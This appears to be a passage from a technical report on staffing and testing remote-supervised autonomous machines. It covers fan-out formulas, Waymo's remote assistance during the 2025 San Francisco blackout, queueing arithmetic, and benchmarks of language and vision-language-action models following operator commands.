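The number of objects fetched rose with team size up to six robots and then levelled off. Teams of six and eight fetched only about three more objects than teams of two, although they reached objects deeper in the maze. They also lost more robots than teams of two and four. The best results came with four to six robots, and the exact number depends on the cost of a lost robot relative to the value of an object. For machines as expensive as haul trucks, this favours the lower end of the range.

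Crandall and Cummings then checked whether fan-out formulas could have predicted the result from a session with a single team size. None of the four methods they tried did so consistently. The basic formula gave higher estimates when the measurements came from sessions with more robots. People with two robots kept interfering with them, which shortened neglect time, while people with eight left each robot alone until it reached its destination. Interaction time hardly changed. The formula with waiting time gave steadier estimates, but they were too low, perhaps partly because it counts time in a queue twice.

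Neglect time therefore depends on how busy the operator is, as well as on the machine. An engineer can use the formula to rule out unworkable plans, but needs a trial with the intended number of machines before settling on that number. The trial should also use realistic machines. Crandall and Cummings warned that their simulated robots always knew exactly where they were, which real robots often don't.

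### Cranes and haul trucks

Suppose a crane moves a container by itself for two minutes and then needs a remote operator for 30 seconds to set it down on a lorry. By the same formula, one operator can serve 120 ÷ 30 + 1 = 5 cranes. If a better camera view cuts the last step to 20 seconds, one operator can serve seven, so the interface can have a large effect on staffing.

A haul truck on a mapped road can run for much longer. If it needs the control room for three minutes after every two hours of running, the formula gives 120 ÷ 3 + 1 = 41 trucks per operator. But suppose one stop in ten requires somebody to drive out to the truck, which takes 40 minutes. Each truck then needs a visit after every 20 hours of running, and one person in the field can serve 1,200 ÷ 40 + 1 = 31 trucks. The mine would run short of people in the field before it ran short in the control room.

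Averages also don't show what happens when one fault affects several machines. Both fan-out formulas treat the machines as independent, but a network failure, a flooded road or a power cut makes many machines need help at once. In the near miss after the wireless trailer failed, recovering the trucks took one person per truck, however many trucks each person normally looked after.

### Waymo's staffing

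Waymo, for example, runs driverless taxis. According to its blog post *Advice, not control* (17 February 2026), it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. The agents respond when a vehicle's software sends a request for advice, and don't watch the vehicles continuously.

The 70 agents include a team in the United States that deals with collisions, the police and other emergency services, so somewhat fewer than 70 are free to answer routine requests. The number of vehicles in use is also below 3,000, because some will be charging or parked at any moment. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that about half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and the other half in the Philippines.

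For comparison, Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles, according to Human Progress, though they have since loosened the rule. Human Progress takes Waymo's ratio as proof that the company's vehicles handle the vast majority of situations alone, and the ratio does support that for an ordinary day. Waymo said its vehicles drove more than four million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides a week, or about 340 miles and 34 rides for each hour an agent is on duty, which is more than anyone could steer by hand.

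The ratio of vehicles to agents doesn't show how much spare capacity there is on a bad day, which depends on how often vehicles request help and how long each answer takes. Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi* noted that the company had still not disclosed how often agents need to step in. According to Particle News, Waymo told the Senate that its software resolves most requests before a human responds, so a count of requests would overstate the agents' work.

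### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) later told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its vehicles spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. that day.

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. It sometimes requests a remote agent's confirmation that it is safe to proceed, and the vehicle waits for the reply. When some lights went out at noon, this worked for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above the usual level and replies began to take longer. Some vehicles waited at dark intersections for a reply and added to the congestion.

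At 5:46 p.m., Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that one of the company's cars was blocking a fire engine headed to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking its vehicles or calling them back to depots. At 8:24 p.m., the chief executive told the mayor that the locations he had reported were clear.

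Most of the vehicles' decisions at dark lights caused no trouble. Three days after the blackout, Waymo reported in its blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its vehicles had crossed more than 7,000 dark lights. But the vehicles also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, long enough for the regulator to count a stop as a "stoppage event" if the vehicle can't proceed without outside help. In more than 96 per cent of these stops, the vehicle eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest somebody had to retrieve it. Waymo cautioned that ordinary congestion and other drivers' behaviour may account for some of the stops.

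Several public accounts disagree about the numbers and causes. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but only 829 were in the area, so it was probably counting stops rather than cars. Its figure of at least 63 manual retrievals agrees with Waymo's percentage. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reported that the mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with their base, whereas Waymo blamed the volume of requests.

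Extra agents would help with a backlog of requests but not with a car that had no connection. Both problems may have occurred, on different streets. The surge of requests that reached the agents shows that many vehicles still had a working link, and Waymo told the hearing described below that the surge had overwhelmed its system.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That fits the evidence fairly well, although the rule that made the cars request help was part of the software.

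### Why the queue can grow so suddenly

A short calculation explains how a service can cope for hours and then get into serious trouble. Let N be the number of machines, X the number of answers all the operators together can give in a minute, and Z the number of minutes between an answer and the same machine's next request. Each machine runs for Z minutes, then waits for the response time R, and then starts again. It makes one request in every Z + R minutes, so the whole fleet makes N ÷ (Z + R) requests a minute. Once the operators are busy all the time, that rate can't exceed X, which gives

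response time = N ÷ X − Z.

The response time includes the time an operator takes to answer. If the formula gives a shorter time than that, the operators have time to spare and the formula doesn't apply. A machine then waits only slightly longer than an operator takes to answer.

The following example uses Waymo's fleet and staffing from February 2026, two months after the blackout. The answer time and the request rates are invented. If an answer takes 10 seconds, one agent can give six a minute and 70 agents can give 420. If each of 3,000 vehicles makes a request five minutes after its last answer, the response time is

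3,000 ÷ 420 − 5 = about 2.1 minutes.

At one request an hour, the fleet makes only about 50 requests a minute, and there is almost no queue.

| Minutes between an answer and the next request | Share of the agents' time in use | Response time | Vehicles stopped at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 12% | About 10 seconds | About 8 |
| 10 | 70% | About 10 seconds | About 50 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.1 minutes | About 900 |
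| 2 | 100% | 5.1 minutes | About 2,160 |

Requests can increase from one an hour to one every ten minutes without a passenger noticing any difference. If they then double to one every five minutes, the response time grows about thirteenfold. The change comes when requests are about seven minutes apart. Response times alone would therefore give a manager little warning, while the share of agents who are busy would show the problem much earlier.

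In the third row, two minutes means that 900 of the 3,000 vehicles are standing still. A stopped vehicle makes no new requests, so the queue stops growing once enough vehicles have stopped that the rest make requests no faster than the agents can answer them.

The calculation is too optimistic in at least one respect, because it assumes every answer takes 10 seconds, although an intersection full of stopped cars probably takes longer to judge than a clear one. The blackout also affected only part of the fleet. If all 70 agents had served only the 829 affected vehicles and answered in 10 seconds, they would have been overwhelmed only if each vehicle asked for help more often than about every 1.8 minutes. With 30-second answers, a request every 5.4 minutes would have been enough. Waymo's actual figures for that evening, including the number of agents on duty, could be quite different.

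Stopped vehicles can also create more work. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Freeing them may require answering one particular car first, and a system that treats every vehicle separately would not do that. He speculated that sorting and assigning requests poorly could have caused longer delays than the shortage of agents alone would have. If so, the same 70 people could do better if the queue put a car blocking a junction ahead of one at a quiet kerb.

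### What the city learned and what Waymo changed

On 2 March 2026, a committee of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, questioned Waymo about the blackout. According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo vehicles had directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters going to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

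At the same hearing, the city's emergency department told the supervisors that its dispatchers had made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services and had spent long periods on hold, once for 53 minutes, as KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported. So while vehicles were waiting for agents, people who could see which vehicle was in the way were also waiting to tell the company.

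Waymo apologised and accepted responsibility for the communication failures. It declined to disclose how long its disabled vehicles had obstructed traffic, its ratio of remote staff to operating vehicles, or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster. Without those figures, the city can't calculate whether a similar surge would overwhelm the agents again.

Most of the changes Waymo has described reduce the number of requests or deal with them sooner. The company can now mark a region as having a blackout, so vehicles there send fewer requests about dark traffic lights, which lengthens Z in the formula. This is efficient because hundreds of vehicles were sending requests partly to confirm the same outage, and agents no longer need to confirm it for each car. A vehicle may still need help to judge whether the junction is clear.

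In the invented example, doubling the interval from five minutes to ten removes the queue without adding to the existing 70 agents, who are then busy 70 per cent of the time. To keep up at five minutes, the company would need at least 97 agents, before allowing for breaks or uneven demand.

Waymo has also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark lights, so it can act before a backlog builds up. It told the hearing that it had introduced a form of triage for operational problems and given its hotline staff more training. These seem like sensible responses to what went wrong, but the company has not published a test of how they perform together during a surge in requests.

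With fewer confirmations, the control AI decides more by itself. Waymo said it had introduced the checks out of caution early in its deployment and was now adapting them to the size of its fleet. How removing a check affects safety depends on how often the human agent would have corrected a mistake. Agents can also give wrong answers, as one did about a school bus, and supervisors who seldom intervene lose practice.

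A company also has to decide what a machine does when no operator answers. Waymo's vehicles waited, so an overload left them standing in the road. The most automated aircraft in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment went ahead after 30 seconds unless the operator objected, so an overload would let bad decisions through. Waiting is clearly better for a haul truck approaching soft ground. A taxi in the middle of a junction would do better to move out of the way before asking, if the software can do that safely. According to Smith, a vehicle is arguably less automated than companies claim if it simply pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not.

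Missy Cummings, who took part in both fan-out studies and later advised the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require companies to keep backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman also called for further permits once a fleet passes a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. The calculation supports part of that argument, since if a fleet doubles and its staff doesn't grow, the staff is saturated at half the request rate per vehicle. But fleet size is only one of the variables, so regulators would do better to ask for the number of agents available and the request rate and answer time in a simulated blackout.

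More agents would not solve every traffic jam, because even an agent who answers within seconds can't get a car out of a street where nothing is moving. On 4 July 2026, Waymo's vehicles got stuck again after a fireworks display near the Golden Gate Bridge, and some had to be towed after their batteries ran down. Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I'm home* reported that the company blamed unplanned road closures for part of the congestion, and there was no report of a backlog of requests. Later that month, Mayor Lurie asked for statewide standards for driverless vehicles during emergencies and major events, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

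## Testing whether the control AI follows instructions in words

An engineer has to measure how often the control AI misunderstands a goal to decide whether the operator should set the excavator a goal or place its bucket point by point. This is hardest with commands in ordinary language, because operators can phrase the same order in many ways, and the control AI may handle one phrasing and fail on another.

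### From a spoken sentence to a controller setting

Hofmann, Piechulek and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface*, built a system that lets operators talk or type to an industrial machine instead of working through menus on a touch screen. The system processes a command such as "Start the process, but with 20% higher speed" in several steps.

1. A speech recogniser turns the recording into text.
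2. A large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, receives the text together with a list of the machine's settings. For each setting, the list gives a name, an address in the controller and the type of value it accepts.
3. The language model picks a tool, which is a small program it can run, and fills in the tool's arguments, such as which setting to change and by how much.
4. The tool connects to the controller through OPC UA, a communication standard for industrial equipment, and writes the new value.
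5. The controller carries out the change or starts the job.
6. The language model reads the tool's result and composes a reply, which a speech synthesiser speaks aloud.

The model has three tools. One reads a setting, one writes a new value, and one adjusts the existing value by an amount or a percentage. For the command above, the model calls the adjusting tool with the speed setting, the number 20 and the word "percent". It then calls the writing tool to put "Apply Coating" into the variable that starts jobs.

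The adjusting tool does the arithmetic for the language model. To reduce a temperature by 10 per cent, the tool looks up the present temperature and does the multiplication, both of which ordinary code does reliably. The model can then make mistakes only in which tools it chooses, what arguments it gives them, or how often it runs them.

Machines can also offer complete skills for a language model to call by name, as *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026) describes. This gives the model fewer numbers to get wrong, but the operator can ask only for jobs that somebody has already programmed.

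### Fifty commands, five models

Hofmann and colleagues tested the language model with a Siemens controller that had four settings: motor speed, temperature and two text fields. They had another language model generate 50 commands, which they then reviewed. Of these, 15 changed one setting, 15 changed two, 10 changed three and 10 changed all four. They counted a command as correct only if every setting it affected ended up with the right value. The commands were typed, so the test did not involve speech recognition.

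Out of 50 commands, GPT-5 mini got 49 right, and GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano got 48 each. Two models that a factory can run on its own computers, gpt-oss:20b and Qwen3:32B, got 45 each. The one-command difference among the GPT-5 models is too small to show that any of them is better.

Across the five models, 15 of the 250 attempts failed, one of them with two errors at once.

| What went wrong | Times | Example |
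|---|---|---|
| Wrong sign | 9 | Told to reduce the speed by 10, GPT-5 raised it by 10 |
| Tool run twice | 3 | Told to increase the speed by 20, Qwen3 raised it by 40 |
| Verb misread | 2 | Told "Drop motorspeed 5", GPT-5 nano set the speed to 5 |
| Tool misused | 1 | Told to adjust the speed to 30, gpt-oss raised it by 30 |
| Question instead of action | 1 | GPT-5 mini asked whether it had understood correctly |

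The most common error came from a missing minus sign. The adjusting tool takes a negative number for a reduction, and the models sometimes left out the sign. They may well have interpreted "reduce" correctly, but the direction of the change depended on that one character. A tool that required the word "increase" or "decrease" as a separate argument would probably prevent many of these errors without a better model, though nobody has tested that here. Hofmann and colleagues also conclude that the design of the tools matters, since even large models made mistakes with them.

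The double execution did harm only because the command was relative. Raising the speed by 20 twice leaves the machine running too fast. Qwen3 also wrote "Done" into a text field twice, but the second write changed nothing. Commands that set a final value are therefore safer to repeat, which also matters when an operator resends a command that may not have arrived.

"Drop motorspeed 5" is a poor instruction that might make a new employee hesitate, but GPT-5 nano did not. In every failure except the question, the controller received a valid value, and there was no obvious reason for it to reject the value. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (2026) examines how even a correctly understood command can be dangerous when the machine is in the wrong state.

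### When a question counts as a failure

GPT-5 mini's only failure was asking a question about the 48th command. Three of the other four models got that command wrong, so it was evidently a good one to ask about. Under the scoring rule, however, a model that asked got the same mark as one that moved a setting in the wrong direction.

The rule is defensible because, if questions counted as correct, a model that queried every command would get a perfect score while wasting the operator's time, which is often the scarcest resource on the link. But a single percentage doesn't distinguish questions from wrong actions. GPT-5 mini had 49 correct actions, one question and no wrong actions, while GPT-5 had 48 correct actions and two wrong ones. For someone choosing a control AI for a large machine, the difference between no wrong actions and two matters more than the difference between 98 and 96 per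 cent.

A model should ask the operator more often when a mistake would waste more time. Suppose a question takes ten seconds of the operator's time and a wrong setting spoils ten minutes of production. If the answer always prevents the mistake, asking saves time whenever the chance of a mistake exceeds 10 ÷ 600, or about 1.7 per cent. GPT-5, with its 4 per cent error rate, would then save time overall even if it asked about every command. If a wrong setting spoils only one minute of production, the threshold rises to about 17 per cent, and most questions would take more time than they save.

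The test also gave the models little reason to ask for clarification, because the researchers had fixed a correct answer to each command in advance. Real operators give vague commands like "a bit faster". A fuller test would include some commands that nobody could carry out without more information, and would accept only a question as the correct response to those.

### From the test bench to the spray-coating machine

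Hofmann and colleagues then moved the system to a machine in which a robot arm sprays a polymer coating onto bundles of wire. Operators can change settings such as the coating length, the robot's speed and the spraying pressure, and can tell the machine to coat a bundle or wipe its nozzle. In a demonstration, the machine coated a wire, cleaned its nozzle, and coated again at a higher speed and over a greater length.

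The paper does not report how often the deployed system, on a spray-coating machine, got commands right. That system also differs from the one tested on the bench. Its operators speak, mostly in German, instead of typing. Its language model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, is much smaller than either of the locally run models on the test bench, and the machine has more settings. The range of 90 to 98 per cent therefore applies only to typed commands to a bench controller, and the spray-coating machine could do better or worse.

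The GPT-5 models in the test date from August 2025, so the scores are also a poor guide to the best models now. Repeating the test would be easy, because the researchers published the commands, the tools and the logged responses. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes two other tests of language models in automation, but neither would show whether the minus signs are still going missing. In one, the system had to turn each of 50 user tasks into a plan. In the other, which had 100 cases, it had to watch a series of events and issue a suitable command.

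### What speech recognition adds

Speech recognisers now make few mistakes in good conditions. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) reports error rates of 0.8 to 2.5 per cent for normal speech across the systems it compared. But a command contains several words. If each has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error in a ten-word command is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18 per cent.

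Many of those errors are harmless, such as a lost "the". Hearing "fifty" as "fifteen" is not.

Recognisers can also drop words. Four of the systems in the same comparison left out 26 to 32 per cent of whispered words. For one of them, most of the loss came from separate software that detects when somebody is speaking, and a more lenient setting cut the missing words from 32 to about 6 per cent. Operators rarely whisper, but one who turns away from the microphone might cause a similar problem. A missing word is also harder to spot than a garbled one, because the remaining words can still form a valid command, as when "Don't start the pump" loses its first word.

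The kind of noise matters as well as its loudness. *Oído* (2026), which presents a recogniser small enough for a five-dollar chip, compares the effects of several noises, each 5 decibels quieter than the speech, or about a third of its power. Car noise raised the share of wrong words by less than 0.3 percentage points and kitchen noise by roughly 1 to 2, but cafeteria noise raised it by 4.7 to 6. Cafeteria noise contains other people's speech, which the recogniser can confuse with the speaker's. A control room where several operators are on the radio may therefore be a worse place for voice commands than the cab of a noisy truck.

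A recogniser may even produce a command when nobody has spoken. Whisper, the widely used recogniser in the spray-coating machine, tends to write a plausible sentence when the audio contains no speech, according to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026). The software that receives the sentence can't distinguish it from one that somebody spoke. Other recognisers have the same fault. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), three strong recognisers produced text for 25 to 29 per cent of a set of noise recordings that should have given none, whereas a model trained to take account of uncertainty did so for 4.5 per cent. Most invented sentences won't resemble an order to a machine, but a button that the operator must hold down while speaking is a cheap way to keep the recogniser from processing sound from an empty room.

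### Voice commands to drones

The errors of the recogniser and the language model can also compound. *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues, 2026) tested the two together on commands to a group of drones. Software generated the commands, and a speech synthesiser spoke them in imitations of 14 recorded voices with 11 accents. Whisper transcribed the speech, and a small language model then had to identify one of 13 actions, such as "land" or "survey", and one of nine targets, each a single drone or a group.

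The researchers ran the test with and without added noise. They also compared a plain version of the language model with one instructed to repair words that sound alike. The figures are percentages of commands.

| Audio | Repairs sound-alike words? | Right action | Right target | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | No | 84.8 | 57.4 | 50.6 |
| Clean | Yes | 91.5 | 75.4 | 70.5 |
| Noisy | No | 76.0 | 51.3 | 42.5 |
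| Noisy | Yes | 84.6 | 70.4 | 62.9 |

Even with clean audio, the best version got the action or the target wrong in about three commands out of ten. Targets caused more errors than actions because the drones had numbers and the teams had colours, and Whisper wrote "too" for "two", "for" for "four" and "read" for "red". It also turned "Drone four, zoom" into "Drone person". The language model could correct many of these errors from context, since "too" after "drone", for example, is almost certainly a number. It even recovered "show feed" from "Sophie".

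A careful speaker would get better results than these percentages suggest. The researchers deliberately left the target out of 15 per cent of commands and garbled some harmless actions into critical ones, such as "report" into "abort". Some of the synthetic speech was hard even for people to understand. But no real operator took part, and people under pressure hesitate, correct themselves and talk over one another. The differences between the rows are therefore more reliable than the individual percentages.

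The repairs also reduced the most serious mistakes, which Ameri and colleagues define as wrongly executed critical commands, such as an unintended landing. Their rate fell from 41 to 15 per cent in noise and from 32 to 7 per cent in clean audio. The paper doesn't make clear which commands these percentages are based on, but even 7 per cent would be far too high for a machine that acted without a further check.

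The language model struggled to tell "abort" from "suspend" when an operator said "stop what you are doing". Suspending a mission makes a drone hover where it is, whereas aborting it makes the drone return or land. Even a perfect transcript of the words wouldn't show which one the operator meant. The paper recommends giving the model exact definitions and examples, but the operator needs to know those definitions too.

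An engineer can avoid part of the problem by choosing words that are easier to recognise. The recogniser had great difficulty with "zoom", which sounds like "soon" and "zone", but almost none with "altitude", even in noise. For example, a mine adding voice control to its trucks could start by renaming Truck Two and Truck Four.

### Robots that turn words directly into motion

In the systems described so far, the operator's words become a tool call or a short list of fields before anything moves. An engineer can read this output, see that the adjustment was 10 when it should have been −10, and write a rule to catch the error. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs the robot's motions, with no intermediate step that a person can easily check. An engineer has to watch what the robot does to find out whether the model interpreted the instruction correctly.

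A robot's success at a task is weak evidence that it understood the instruction. Suppose a table holds one carrot and one plate, and in training the robot has always put the carrot on the plate. It will do so again when told to, but it might also do so with no instruction, because the picture alone is enough to choose the task.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, found that models can ignore their instructions on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks for robot arms. When they gave a model called OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success rate on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they asked models for a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to carry on with the original task. In an earlier test, rewording the instructions had reduced success less than most other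 changes. That result could mean that the models ignored the instructions, rather than that they understood language well.

### Scene entropy

Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, measure how much a robot needs the instruction. Their "scene entropy" uses the same bits as the earlier calculation of an operator's output. It is the uncertainty that remains about the task after one has seen the starting scene:

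scene entropy = −Σ p(s) Σ p(t|s) log₂ p(t|s).

Here p(s) is the share of training demonstrations that start from scene s, and p(t|s) is the share of those that show task t. If every scene has only one task, the entropy is zero and the instruction adds no information about the task. If a scene has 16 equally common tasks, the instruction has to supply log₂(16), or 4 bits.

The RoboFollow benchmark has 75 training tasks and six starting scenes. Four scenes have 16 tasks each, one has seven and one has four. With equal numbers of demonstrations per task, the average is

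(64 × 4 + 7 × 2.81 + 4 × 2) ÷ 75 = 3.78 bits,

which is like choosing among about 14 equally likely tasks. Four of the LIBERO task groups average 0.88 bits, and two of those have no scene entropy at all. One of the two is the group on which the blank instruction made so little difference to OpenVLA-OFT.

The same reasoning applies to a test site for haul trucks. If the road leads to a single dump, a safe arrival shows that the truck can drive, but not that it follows the operator's instructions. Testing that requires a junction with several dumps the truck could plausibly go to, and the operator has to name different ones on different runs.

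### How RoboFollow separates understanding from skill

Guo and colleagues trained nine models on these tasks in simulation and tested them at four levels. The examples come from a scene with coloured balls, a cylinder and several similar blocks.

| Level | Layout | Instruction | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | As in training | As in training | Pick up the block to the right of the red ball |
| L1 | Objects swapped | As in training | The same words, after the red and green balls change places |
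| L2 | As in training | New combination of familiar words | Pick up the block to the left of the red cylinder |
| L3 | Objects swapped | New combination of familiar words | Pick up the block to the right of the green ball |

The robots had already practised every motion they needed, so no failure could be due to an unfamiliar movement. The benchmark also scores intent and execution separately. Intent is whether the robot goes for the right object, place or path, and execution is whether it completes the physical step. A robot that reaches for the correct block but drops it still gets credit for intent. To earn full marks, a robot also has to stop when the task is finished.

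π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, did best on average. These are its intent scores, in per cent, with the last column showing the trained scenes when the instruction was empty.

| Kind of instruction | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 | L0, empty instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 99.1 | 45.5 | 58.0 | 44.9 | 16.0 |
| Object properties | 100.0 | 77.5 | 32.4 | 34.2 | 16.6 |
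| Path and orientation | 85.0 | 66.9 | 30.0 | 42.5 | 6.4 |
| Simple logic | 84.1 | 34.0 | 33.6 | 22.9 | 20.4 |

The last column shows that π0.5 was using the words. In the trained scenes, it scored 99.1 per cent on spatial relations with the instruction and 16 per cent without it. But it seems to have learned, at least in part, to connect a whole phrase with a place on the table. After the balls changed places, the arm often went to the wrong block when asked for "the block to the right of the red ball". Six of the nine models scored zero on that test.

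Poor motor skill doesn't explain the fall either. On spatial relations with swapped objects, π0.5 scored 45.5 per cent for intent and 43.8 per cent for execution, so it usually completed the task once it had chosen the right block. The bottleneck, as defined in this report, was choosing the right block from the instruction, and a more precise arm would have barely improved execution.

Rewording an instruction could lower the completion rate as much as changing the layout. One instruction used in training was to move a slab while avoiding a red one. The test version was to pass over a green one, which required the same route. With instructions reworded in this way, π0.5's completion rate fell from 81.3 per cent to zero.

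A small trial on a real robot also supports this. π0.5 succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts with instructions it had been trained on and in 6 of 40 with new ones. The two sets asked for different tasks, so a difference in difficulty may explain part of the gap. All six successes with new instructions came from requests for "the blue cube" and "the larger blue object", which were probably the same thing. In another attempt, the robot went for the blue cube when the instruction asked for the red one, so it may simply have had a habit of picking up the blue cube.

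Asking the control AI questions about what it sees cannot replace such tests. Guo and colleagues combined software for moving a robot with a vision-language model that correctly answered 19 of 20 questions about a scene. Yet the combined system's intent score was only 6.3 per cent with swapped objects, because the model's information about the scene did not reach the arm.

### Naming an object that isn't there

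*InstructMove* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports quite different results for the same model, π0.5, in scenes that also contain several objects a robot could reasonably pick up. In 100 scenes, the model reached the requested object 74 per cent of the time. When the scene stayed the same but the instruction named another visible object, it reached that one 72 per cent of the time, so the words did redirect it. It did almost as well with categories of object that were absent from its training on the benchmark.

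In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) tested π0.5 on LIBERO scenes. The model succeeded in 93.8 per cent of attempts at the original tasks but in only 21.4 per cent when they changed what the instruction asked for. When they changed the destination, it failed all 260 attempts.

The difference is most likely due to training. Most LIBERO layouts come with only one task, which teaches a model to ignore the words, whereas the InstructMove training scenes contained other objects the model could have reached for. The tests also measured different things, and reaching an object is easier than finishing a task. There is no general answer to whether π0.5 follows instructions, so an engineer has to test the version trained for the particular machine.

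Relations between objects remained hard even in InstructMove. When the robot had to choose between two objects of the same kind by their position, such as the cup to the left of the bowl, the four models reached the right one in 36 to 51 per cent of attempts. Choosing at random would be right 50 per cent of the time.

The most worrying result for a large machine is that π0.5 reached for objects even when Zhao and colleagues gave it no valid target. With an empty instruction, it reached for some object in every scene. When the instruction named an object that wasn't there, it reached for something else in 99 per cent of scenes and lifted something in 66 per cent. The instruction influenced which object the robot took, but the robot would take one regardless. A crane that behaved this way would lift a different container if told to lift one that had already left the yard.

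The engineer gives the control AI an instruction that mentions an object that isn't there, then checks that the machine stays still or asks for clarification. This test is easy to run because it needs no special scene or equipment.

### Telling a robot how to do the job

Most of these tests measure whether the robot picks the right task, but operators also need to tell it how to do the task. For example, "Stop short of the soft edge" changes only how the truck gets to its destination.

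Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, tested such "how-level" instructions on five models in simulation. They collected failed attempts and had another AI model write a correction for each, such as grasping an object lower down. They then repeated each attempt in three ways: with a new random seed and no correction, with the correction, and with the opposite correction.

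Three general-purpose models succeeded 28.2 per cent of the time with a plain retry, 12.8 per cent with the correction and 11.8 per cent with the opposite correction. For two models designed to follow instructions better, the rates were 11.2, 6.8 and 3.4 per cent, in the same order.

The comparison with the retry is a little unfair, because the corrected attempts kept the random seed that had already led to failure. The comparison between good advice and its opposite doesn't have that problem, and the difference was not statistically significant for any of the five models. A few of the corrections were probably wrong, since only 44 of the 50 checked matched the actual failure, but that is too few to explain the result.

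The general-purpose models' success rate fell from 69.4 to 56.5 per cent when a second AI model watched the robot and kept adding instructions for the next small step. A human operator who talks a machine through a job may likewise make it less likely to succeed.

Park and colleagues suspected that the training data was the cause. One sentence usually covers a whole demonstration, so the words stay the same while the robot's motion changes from second to second. They added sentences describing each segment of the motion and retrained the models. In about 84 per cent of cases, the arm then moved further in the stated direction when given a correction than when given the opposite one. Without the extra sentences, the figure was about 53 per cent, where chance would give 50.

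The change did not consistently make the robots more successful, so the researchers built tasks that depended on the instruction. In one, a transparent barrier blocked one side of a carrot, and the robot could learn which side was open only from the instruction. In every successful attempt, regardless of the model, the robot went over the barrier. The retrained models had learned mostly about directions, and their training sentences rarely mentioned approaching an object from a particular side.

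An invisible barrier is an artificial test, as the paper concedes, but it closely resembles the soft ground at the dump. There, the truck's sensors register a normal edge, and the operator's sentence is the only evidence of danger. The paper's results suggest that these models are least likely to follow an instruction in such cases, where following it matters most. A no-go area on a map, enforced by ordinary code, is a safer way to pass on that kind of information.

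### Whether better training solves the problem

More varied training might remove many of these failures. Physical Intelligence reports that its newer model, π0.7, follows instructions better after training on more diverse data with richer context, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. This is the developer's own finding, and none of the benchmarks above included π0.7, but it is plausible given how much the extra sentences changed the robots' response to directions.

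A test on a real robot also supports this. When Zhao and colleagues trained π0.5 on 200 real demonstrations, it reached the right object in 19 of 50 attempts. When they added 2,000 simulated demonstrations with a wider range of objects, it did so in 34 of 50.

Training on more tasks doesn't always help. Hou and Zhao raised π0.5's success on a single new task from about 4 to 90 per cent by training on it, but the model may only have memorised the task. Training on five new tasks and one original task raised success on the new ones from zero to 28 per cent, but when they added the rest of the 40 original tasks, it fell to 4 per cent. They used a light form of retraining on one graphics card, so a developer with far more data and computing power could get a better result.

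The tests could all make the models look worse than they are. Researchers took a general model and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on a small set of demonstrations, typically 50 or 100 per task. Zhao and colleagues point out that this can damage abilities the model already had, so the fine-tuning may have caused some of the failures. But a company that wants a robot for its own site would probably also fine-tune a model on a similarly small number of demonstrations, and would have the same problem.

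Guo and colleagues doubled the number of demonstrations and used up to five wordings per instruction. Both changes helped somewhat, but large gaps remained. They did not try training with objects in many different positions, which seems the most obvious remedy for a robot that associates phrases with places.

All of these robots were also arms working on a table with small objects, mostly in simulation, so the percentages from these tests don't give the error rate of an excavator. The test methods transfer better. On a closed site, an engineer can keep the scene fixed and change the instruction, then keep the instruction and move the objects. In each test, the engineer can record separately whether the machine chose the right thing and whether it did the work properly.

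## Checking a command before the machine acts

Checking a command before a machine acts means confirming both what the operator meant and that the machine may do it now. A control AI can understand "start the conveyor" perfectly when starting it could injure a fitter whose arm is inside the machine. The two checks need different information, because only the operator knows the intended meaning, while whether the conveyor may start depends on guards, sensors and rules that the operator may not be able to see.

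### Read-back on the radio

Aviation has some of the best measurements of read-back. The pilot reads back each instruction, and the air traffic controller listens for differences. Nuclear control rooms use much the same routine. AVweb's *Misheard Mistakes* explains that in the United States, official guidance says only that pilots "should" read back altitudes, headings and runways, while air traffic controllers must make sure the read-back is correct.

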